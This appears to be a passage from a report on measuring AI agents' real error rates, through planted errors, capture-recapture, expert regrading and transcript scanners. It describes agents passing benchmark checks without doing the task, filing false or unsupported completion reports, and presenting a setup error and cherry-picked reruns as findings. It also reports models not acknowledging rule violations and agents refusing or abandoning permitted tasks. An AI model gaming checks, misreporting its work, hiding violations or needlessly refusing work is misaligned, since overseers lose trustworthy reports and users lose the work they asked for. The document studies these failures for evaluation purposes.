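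With the agents' help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the number of different strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. The students as a group had already tried every strategy without help, so the agents spread known strategies to more people but didn't add new ones. Some students also said the suggestions led them to write more messages in the same style.

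The students mostly followed the AI when judging what they had found. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 96% of those the student recorded the same type of failure. The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. With the AI, they rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when working alone.

A high rate of agreement with the AI shows over-reliance only if the AI was often wrong, and there are signs that it was. By the study's count, only 51 of the 310 messages provoked a failure, and some students complained that the agent flagged harmless behaviour. But the two counts may be based on different definitions, and the study's design can't separate the effects of the three agents. Most of the students were also new to this work and had little time, so professional reviewers might disagree with the AI more often.

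These experiments support letting an AI judge suggest where to look, but having the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the judge's. That order is essential when the verdicts are for a calibration set, because agreement between the two is not evidence that the judge is accurate if the reviewer copied its verdict.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Someone puts outputs with known failures into the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. Dividing the number of real failures found by this catch rate gives an estimate of how many there were:

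estimated failures = failures found / catch rate

Suppose the reviewer finds 8 failures in 200 real outputs and catches 70% of the planted ones. The sample probably contained about 11.4 failures (8 / 0.70), so the estimated error rate is 5.7% rather than 4%. The planted outputs don't count among the 200 or the 8.

The catch rate is itself an estimate. If the 70% comes from 14 catches among 20 planted errors, its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, and that alone means the estimated error rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 8.8%. With 70 catches among 100, the range for the error rate narrows to between 5.1% and 6.7%. The random draw of the 200 outputs adds more uncertainty than either of these ranges.

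Planting more errors won't correct the estimate if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the 8 failures imply 20 in the sample, an error rate of 10%. A catch rate depends on the planted errors as well as the reviewer, and the one-in-three to one-in-two range in Dong and colleagues' experiment suggests that difficulty makes a large difference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

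The kind of error matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the reviewers caught 93. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A test that plants only wrong numbers would not measure how well a reviewer notices missing information. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

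Real failures that once got past review make better test material. The mammograms that Evans and colleagues planted included older scans that a radiologist had read as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. A company could similarly plant faulty outputs that customers later reported. Such tests would still leave out failures that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to see.

Planting too many errors at once would also distort the catch rate being measured. A sample of 200 with 10 real failures has an error rate of 5%, and adding 20 planted ones raises the rate in the reviewer's queue to nearly 14%. The reviewer may then catch a larger share than usual because of the prevalence effect. Planting two a week for ten weeks gives the same number of tests with little change to the ordinary work. The company needs a reliable way to keep the planted outputs from reaching customers.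 Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names and blocked them from any official reading.

Some employers might plant errors to keep reviewers alert. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed in images with known answers and gave people immediate feedback on them. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images. When their share of the images with known answers rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result from Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. A catch rate measured while errors were being planted wouldn't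 apply after the planting stopped.

### Estimating missed errors with two reviewers

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, needs no planted errors. Two people review the same outputs without conferring. Suppose one finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If those 12 failures are 60% of the total, there are 20 in all:

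estimated failures = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The reviewers found 16 different failures between them, and both missed about four, for an estimated total of 20. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. One fewer failure in common would raise the total to 24, and one more would lower it to about 17.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to catch a failure the first caught than one the first missed. If some failures are harder to see than others, both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate of the total will be too low. Suppose there are 20 failures, ten easy and ten hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each easy one and a 20% chance of catching each hard one. Each will find about 11, with 8.5 in common on average, which gives an estimate of about 14. Together the reviewers will already have found 13 or 14 different failures,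 so they would wrongly conclude that they had found nearly all of them.

How often two reviewers miss the same failure depends on how much the failures vary. When people look for a letter T among Ls, they miss 5% to 10% of targets. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites evidence that these misses are largely random, meaning that missing a target once hardly changes the chance of missing it again in the same image. But when images mixed two kinds of target, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, nearly twice the 6.8% expected if misses were random. Both studies tested each person twice, and two different people might miss different targets. But agents' outputs vary far more than these images do, so two reviewers are likely to miss some of the same failures.

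Even in a large group, everyone can miss the same error. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation and only the AI detected the mistake, so comparing the experts' lists could not have revealed it.

The estimate of total failures would be worse if both reviewers saw the same AI assessment. If each copied most of the AI's findings, they might report 11 failures each, with 10 in common. That implies a total of about 12, no matter how many the AI missed.

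Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of failures. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording, their lists will overlap little even if both are thorough. False alarms have a similar effect because two reviewers rarely raise the same one. Adding three false alarms to each list in the example would raise the estimate from 20 to about 33, so somebody has to confirm every reported failure before the calculation. This may be difficult when people dispute the standard, as when software maintainers disagree about other people's patches.

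For the company in this example, planting errors takes much less time. Reviewing 20 planted errors takes a little over three hours, plus the time to prepare them. To compare two reviewers on 20 real failures at an error rate of 5%, both would have to read 400 outputs, which would take about 133 hours in total. They could reach 20 sooner by reading outputs that the judge had rejected, where failures are more common, but the catch rate there may be higher than in a random sample. A smaller job for the second reviewer would be to reread some of the outputs that the first has passed. Any failures found this way may differ from the planted errors, and they can be added to the next set of tests.

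## What experts find when they regrade work that passed

Planted errors can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. To find those, a company can take outputs that an automatic check accepted, ask specialists to judge them as they would a colleague's work, and have them give a reason for each rejection.

If specialists regrade a random sample of the accepted outputs, the share they reject estimates the error rate among all accepted work. They should also regrade a few rejected outputs, because regrading only accepted work can't show how much good work the check wrongly rejected.

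### Code that passed its tests

In March 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a study of this kind using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs described earlier. The reviewers were four maintainers, who help decide which changes their projects accept, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 reported issues. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

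The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR did not tell them who or what had written it. Unlike in a real review, the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, because the code was an old version, so they had to rely on being told that the changes had passed a set of tests. The researchers also deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' work look a little better than it was.

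Reviewers differ in taste, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though they rated the average one as about 90% of the way to being ready to merge.

The researchers then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted score = share of issues with an accepted change / 0.68

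If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is therefore 50%. This adjustment is the earlier correction for a judge's mistakes, with the maintainer as the judge, s = 0.68 and a = 0. It assumes that maintainers reject good changes equally often whether a person or an agent wrote them, and that they never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad changes, the adjusted scores are too high.

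On average, the maintainers' scores were 34.9 points below the automated test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, so the human baseline accounts for almost a third of the raw gap. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues on average, so a 24-point gap means maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the passing changes, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. METR summarises this as roughly half.

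The baseline is uncertain too. The maintainers accepted 32 of 47 human changes, which gives a 95% interval from 53% to 81% and would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large. But the result was similar when the researchers used a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it at least 80% ready to merge. The models still scored only about half as well as they had on the tests.

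The tests seem to have wrongly rejected fixes less often than they wrongly passed them. The 31 changes that failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%.

### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Another was that the change broke a different part of the program. The most serious was that the change didn't properly fix the reported fault, although it had passed tests written to check whether the fault was fixed.

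The mix of reasons for rejecting changes varied from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional changes that passed were poorly written. A company that tracked only test results would have seen a clear improvement, even though its maintainers would have had about as many changes to send back or rewrite as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

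These results don't show that agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025 and has had several successors, so the gap may be quite different for current agents. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which is some evidence that the gap was growing. But that difference fell to 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, when the researchers counted only models that were the best available when released.

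An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its changes for five kinds of problem and judged that none was ready to merge.

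| Problem | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but the changes that passed had documentation and formatting about as bad as those that failed. Four passing changes are far too few to estimate what share is ready to merge. If half of all passing changes were ready, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time, so this result doesn't conflict with the later one.

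The forerunner also measured how much work a rejected output still needs. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed the tests, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. METR calls the repair times very rough, but they suggest that a company could save time with agents even if it never accepts their work as delivered, provided that someone does the repairs.

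### Research and design work

Software comes with tests, but a specialist's judgement may be the only check on a chart or a research plan. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *How close is AI to taking my job?*, which proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly measuring how well AI does them. Senior researcher Anson Ho tried this and found that agents failed every task.

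*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea in October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research project planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

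The rubric listed what Epoch would expect of an employee's work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues think Epoch could hand over a task once a model met 100% of the criteria. They write that Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, covers six more models, again graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, so that work would pass if the company applied the contractor standard instead.

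A model can score 82% on a set of criteria and still rarely produce work that is ready to use. If an output has to meet ten criteria, and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per criterion, it will do so about 1% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, because a report with one weak section often has others, but the share of criteria met can still be much higher than the share of outputs that meet them all. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* gives an example from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks based on long office projects. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

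The criteria a model misses may also be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. A reviewer adding up points would give credit for the suggestions, even though the researcher would still have most of the work to do.

Graders can compare the whole output with a professional's instead of adding up scores on separate criteria. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis. It measures the share of projects on which human evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. This is a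 demanding standard, since some work that falls short of a professional's may still be good enough for a customer.

### A setup error reported as a finding

One failure in Epoch's October test is an especially good example of what a specialist can add. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment that evaluated other models, which required a limit on how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model could produce in each run. According to Hong and colleagues, Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

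An error like this can distort every comparison in a report. Suppose two models both answer 90% of questions correctly when the limit is high enough. One works briefly and hits the limit in 4% of its runs, while the other reasons at length and hits it in 40%. Across both models, 22% of the runs return nothing. If the report counts those runs as wrong answers, the first model scores 86% and the second 54%. The report would then recommend the first model because of a setting in the experiment, even though the two models are equally good.

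Every number in such a report could be accurate. A program that recomputed the scores from the logs would get the same results, and an automated judge might find that the conclusion follows from the table. A person who has run similar experiments would probably be suspicious of so many empty answers and rerun a few with a higher limit to see whether answers appeared, which would show that the limit was the cause.

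Once somebody has recognised the problem, a short program can detect it by counting the runs that ended at the token limit, and can stop the report if there are more than a few. A specialist still has to find the first case and recognise the same mistake in an unfamiliar form.

Researchers at Epoch found another kind of misreported result when they asked agents to invent a new method for training models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made little progress and then repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary from run to run, so the best of many can make a useless method look effective. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level.

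Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes this kind of failure hard to catch by checking one statement at a time. The evidence was in the transcripts, where Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

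### What automatic checks miss

Some of the failures that specialists found were breaches of convention, where the agent's code worked but didn't follow the project's style or lacked documentation. These are often the easiest to prevent, because the company can write the convention into the agents' instructions and check parts of it with a program, as formatting tools already do for code. But many conventions aren't written down, and the company may discover them only when a specialist objects.

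Failures of judgement are harder to turn into rules. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model produced a chart so full of information that it communicated nothing clearly. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. A program can check that a chart has the right data, colours and labels, but the cluttered chart might pass all of these checks. A rule such as "no more than five labels" would catch this case but would also reject a good chart that needs six.

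An output can also look better than the work behind it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model remained flawed. A judge that saw only the picture would have had no reason to object, but an architect would open the model because a builder has to work from it.

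Misread results, such as the empty runs and the lucky reruns, may be the most harmful of these failures, because other people will base decisions on them. Having another model regrade the work may not help, since Hong found that models preferred their own output even to better work by people.

### Why these figures are not error rates

None of these studies measured how often agents fail in ordinary use. A company's error rate depends on which tasks it gives to agents, and researchers choose tasks for other reasons. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing the task makes sense in a test of what models still can't do, but the average then leaves out work that agents already do well, which is the work a company is most likely to give them.

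The results also depend on who did the grading. METR's four maintainers were the ones who answered an email and agreed to take part. METR showed that the agents' test results on the three projects were close to those on the whole benchmark, so the issues were probably of typical difficulty, but this comparison doesn't measure whether the maintainers were typically strict. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx. Each change had only one reviewer, so readers can't tell whether a gap reflects a strict maintainer or a project with high standards. Large open-source projects need unusually consistent code, which may not be necessary for an internal tool with two users.

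Epoch's tests have a related problem, because one organisation wrote the rubric and graded the work against its own expectations. People might not score 100% either, just as METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged. Each task was also attempted only once, so a failure such as the low token budget shows that a leading model can make the mistake, but not how often it does.

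A company can estimate how much of its agents' passing work an expert would reject by having an expert regrade a random sample. Suppose a senior engineer reviews 50 randomly chosen agent-written code changes that passed their tests and rejects 12 of them, or 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 38%. The sample also includes 20 older changes that colleagues wrote and merged. The engineer isn't told which ones they are, and rejects three. Dividing the 76% acceptance rate for agents by the 85% rate for people gives an adjusted score of 89%.

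But twenty human changes are too few for a reliable baseline. The true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from 62% to 97%, and because of that uncertainty alone, the adjusted score could be anywhere from just under 80% to the maximum of 100%. The company could add a few human changes to the queue each week until it had about a hundred. The reasons for the 12 rejections are useful much sooner. If reviewers mentioned missing documentation in seven of them, the company can change the agents' instructions that day and add a documentation check to the next batch.

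## Searching transcripts for a known failure

When an expert discovers a failure such as Epoch's low token limit, the company will want to know which other runs it affected. The company can search the transcripts with a scanner, a program or model prompt that looks for one defined behaviour. A scanner can cover all 10,000 of the week's transcripts, but it won't find kinds of failure that nobody has described yet.

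### What a transcript reveals

An agent can reach an acceptable result through a faulty process. For example, it may refund a customer without first confirming that the customer is eligible. If the customer is eligible, only the transcript shows that the agent skipped the check. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which studies what model judges miss when they see only an agent's final answer, includes this among its failure types. It also includes acting against something the agent has already read, such as refunding a different amount from the one authorised.

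The transcript also records the conditions the agent worked in, such as a missing program, a website that wouldn't load or a tool that returned errors. If these caused the failure, the company has to repair the environment, and rewriting the agent's instructions won't help.

A reviewer can also check what an agent says it did against the transcript. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 work reports with the logs behind them and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Even so, the agents had often done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project.

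The 37% comes from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. The standard was also strict, because even a true claim counted as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence in the log.

An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that were inconsistent with the logs, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. In some, the agent wrote that code worked or had passed checks when the final version had never been run. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure were inconsistent with the logs. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, 81% of completion claims (267 of 331) were correct, and the share was lower in longer runs.

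### Building a scanner in seven steps

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with several partners on a standard procedure for such searches. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) illustrates the procedure with Inspect Scout, a free tool for reading transcripts and running scanners on them. The example comes from tests such as Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of characters.

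1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether anything had made the test results invalid.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They put 1,247 transcripts into one database, in a common format, and removed empty and incomplete runs. A company looking for failures should be more careful about removing runs, since an incomplete run may itself be a failure.
3. **Explore the logs.** Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the low-scoring transcripts. Some agents had declined steps as too dangerous, and others had stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those in other words.
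4. **Refine the question.** They narrowed the question to whether refusals were causing failures. They also listed the signs to look for, including indirect ones such as changing the subject.
5. **Build the scanner.** They wrote a prompt that sorts transcripts into four classes: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal. The scanner read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and then do the work. On early trials with 10 and then 20 transcripts, it sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so they clarified the prompt.
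6. **Validate it.** A researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand, and the scanner chose the same class for 99% of them.
7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals by model, and could also have rerun the affected tasks.

The 99% agreement is probably higher than most scanners will achieve, because one person did the labelling and refusals are fairly easy to recognise. During validation, the researchers also found agents that gave up after declaring a task unsolvable. They added this behaviour to their definition of indirect refusal and tested the new prompt on the same transcripts. They would need transcripts that hadn't influenced the prompt's wording to find out how well the final version works.

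Dubois and colleagues also recommend prompting the scanner to explain its decision before giving it and to cite the messages it relied on. Inspect Scout includes both instructions automatically. Scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and a citation lets a person check the flag without reading the whole log. A company that changes the model behind a scanner has to validate the scanner again, because another model may respond differently to the same prompt.

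### Refusals in 6,390 runs

In October 2025, UK AISI published an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Normally, it would mainly have reported the share of tasks each model solved.

One model's transcripts stood out because about 30% of them were around 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the agent's messages were apologies for not being able to comply. It usually submitted these apologies as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The success rate counted these runs as failures to solve the task, although the agent had never tried. Counting messages was enough to find this problem without a language model.

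Other models tried for a while and then gave up. In transcripts from ten unsolved tasks, scanners found that three models often declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. Such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of each model's messages.

Whether a scanner counts transcripts or messages can change the result. For one of the newest models, a keyword search found a refusal phrase in 10% of transcripts. The model-based scanners, which measured the share of messages on a smaller set of tasks, found almost no refusals. One refusal among several hundred messages barely raises that share, even if the agent did no more work after it.

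UK AISI checked its scanners only by looking at some positive and negative results, so it has no estimate of their precision (the share of flagged items that are real) or recall (the share of real cases flagged). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Running one scanner on 90 long transcripts cost about £30, or 33p each. At that price, searching 10,000 transcripts for one behaviour would cost about £3,300. Most agents' transcripts would be much shorter and so cost less to scan, and a keyword search costs almost nothing.

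### Passing the check without doing the task

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its logs for runs in which an agent passed a benchmark's check without doing the intended task. For example, an agent might find a published answer or write code that passes the tests without fixing the bug. The same behaviour in a company would produce work that passes every automatic check but fails in use.

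CAISI had three models review each transcript. Each model received the benchmark's score for the run, information about the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The rubric had an "other" category for unexpected cases. Each model rated its confidence in a flag from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

People then confirmed each reported case of an agent passing this way, and CAISI found few. On Cybench, GPT-5 found a published answer in three runs and o3 in one. Of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two by consulting a later version of the code, and o4-mini passed five without a proper fix. Several models also passed tasks on a third benchmark, CVE-Bench, by unintended means. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model guessed at the answer to at least one Cybench task,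 but no guess was right.

A random sample of 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have had a 59% chance of missing all five cases. CAISI warns that its full search may also have missed some.

CAISI doesn't give a false-alarm rate. It began with deliberately oversensitive reviewers, had people check the flags, and then tightened the rubric. The reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones until they were given the intended solution. Clearer rules in the agents' own instructions also reduced false alarms. These findings are a good reason for a company to give the scanner the original instructions and an example of properly completed work.

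### Why most flags may be false

Suppose that in 50 of the week's 10,000 runs, the agent says it checked a figure against the company's database but never did. A scanner has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of the transcripts without the failure. It will flag 45 of the 50 real cases and 199 of the other 9,950 transcripts, so only 18% of its 244 flags will be real.

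If p is the share of transcripts that contain the failure, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The same scanner can therefore look excellent or poor depending on how common the failure is.

| Transcripts with the failure | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 199 | 18% |
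| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Published precision figures often come from data in which the failure is common. Yang and colleagues built a detector for unfaithful claims that had 91% precision and 87% recall. Their results imply that about a fifth of the claims they tested were unfaithful, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the others. If only 0.5% of claims were unfaithful, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have 16% precision.

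Other detectors have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for finding invented citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are invented, the best independent tool has a precision of about 16%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers attacks rather than quality failures, but the arithmetic is the same. When 2% of runs had been attacked, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 12% when all the other runs were ordinary and 4% when they were all difficult. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own mix of work, including good work that resembles the failure.

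A tool's summary score can hide a high proportion of false flags. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, Inspect Scout's main validation score is balanced accuracy, which averages recall and the percentage of other transcripts correctly left unflagged. The scanner in this example has 90% recall and correctly leaves 98% of other transcripts unflagged, so it would score 94%, although more than four in five of its flags are false. Inspect Scout also reports precision, but precision will be higher in a validation set with many failures than in ordinary work.

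Even 18% precision is useful. On average, a reviewer who checks 200 random transcripts will find one of the 50 failures, while one who checks 200 of the 244 flagged transcripts will find about 37. Checking all 244 at ten minutes each would take about 41 hours, but many would take less if the scanner cites the right messages.

Reducing false alarms would save more work than improving recall. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the scanner would raise only 95 flags, and 45 of them would still be real failures. Raising recall to 100% would find five more failures and leave all 199 false alarms.

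Combining scanners can reduce false alarms, but the scanners may then miss more real cases. Mohl and colleagues had two models look for runs in which the agent had access to the answer. Counting a flag from either model gave 75% recall and 37% precision. A stricter rule that gave more weight to agreement raised precision to 64%, but recall fell to 39%.

### Estimating what the scanner missed

People who read only the flagged transcripts can calculate the scanner's precision but not its recall. They might confirm 45 real failures, for example, without knowing whether the scanner missed five others or 500. To estimate recall, they also have to read a random sample of the transcripts the scanner didn't flag.

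This takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. In the example, five of the 9,756 unflagged transcripts contain the failure, and a random sample of 200 will contain none of the five about 90% of the time. But by the same reasoning as the rule of three, a sample of 200 with no failures is also consistent with up to about 145 missed failures, so recall could be as low as 24%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the reviewer would need to read about 2,150 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no failures.

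Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring recall usefully takes about 100 confirmed failures. If 0.5% of transcripts contain the failure, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 at random to find that many. They instead aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark for each kind of flaw, and then weighted each transcript by the number of transcripts it represented.

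For unclear instructions about the form of an answer, weighting lowered one scanner's estimated recall from 70% to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%. The scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 cases that people confirmed, but each case it missed represented many more unread transcripts.

Their scanners for tool failures are closer to what a company would need, but neither worked well. One had 74% recall and 16% precision, and the other had 17% recall and 12% precision. Failed commands are common in agents' logs, and most of them don't matter. CORE-Bench, for example, leaves out some software on purpose because installing it is part of the task, but one scanner often flagged the missing software as a fault.

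The human graders in this study could see the scanners' results, which Dubois and colleagues advise hiding from graders. A team can also test a scanner's recall without extra reading by running it on transcripts of failures found in other ways, such as through customer complaints or random checks, and counting how many it flags. Complaints will overrepresent the failures that customers notice.

### Long logs, missing records and stated reasoning

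Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. UK AISI first scanned whole transcripts, then got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time. Scanning single messages works for finding refusals, but it can't detect a skipped step, because that requires looking at several messages together. For the refund example, a program could extract the tool calls and check that an eligibility lookup came before each refund.

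Simple rules also make mistakes. *CURA* tried to detect agents stuck in a loop with a rule that looked for repeated sequences of actions. The rule agreed with a person on 12 of 15 long runs, but it flagged legitimate repetition, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches.

Some questions can't be answered from the log. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records didn't show the state of the work. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a helper agent that reported a comprehensive search, although the visible log contained no matching tool calls. The main agent then treated the helper's finding as confirmed. The helper may never have searched, or the system may not have saved its tool calls. A company can prevent missing records by saving every helper agent's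 tool calls and recording which version of a file each test used.

A scanner can also apply too strict a standard of evidence. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said that installing software had created a particular file. The detector flagged the claim because no later step had confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted it because the file had been absent before the installation and a successful installation normally creates it.

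An agent's own account of its work can't replace the record of its actions. In 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined runs in which models had broken a task's rules or gone outside its scope. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. One model chose how much reasoning to write for each action, and rarely wrote any for these violations.

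These were security tests, and an agent may be more likely to mention a skipped database check. But a scanner that reads only the agent's reasoning will miss any failure the agent didn't mention there. To find the 50 runs with the unchecked figure, the scanner should look for the database query itself instead of trusting the agent's statement that it ran one.

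## Discovering and naming recurring failures

Somebody has to describe a failure before a scanner can look for it. Researchers at Epoch recognised the low token limit because they had run similar experiments themselves, but a company can't rely on the right specialist happening to read each flawed report. It needs a regular way to turn failed outputs into a short list of named failure modes. It can then use a scanner to count cases of each mode, or sample the work most prone to it as a separate stratum.

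### Reading failures and grouping the notes

The manual method needs only readers and time.

1. A reader goes through failed outputs and their transcripts, and writes a sentence or two in ordinary words about what went wrong in each.
2. The reader puts together the notes that describe the same mistake.
3. For each group, the reader writes a definition, with an example that belongs and a similar one that doesn't.
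4. Two or more people apply the definitions to new failures without conferring.
5. Where they disagree, they revise the definitions and try again on fresh cases.

Writing notes on the failures before defining categories keeps the reader from forcing each failure into an existing category. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used such notes to test their list of ways AI agents go wrong when they debate a question. Three annotators described the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing the list. Of these errors, 98.1% fitted one of the list's broad categories and 93.4% fitted one of its detailed ones.

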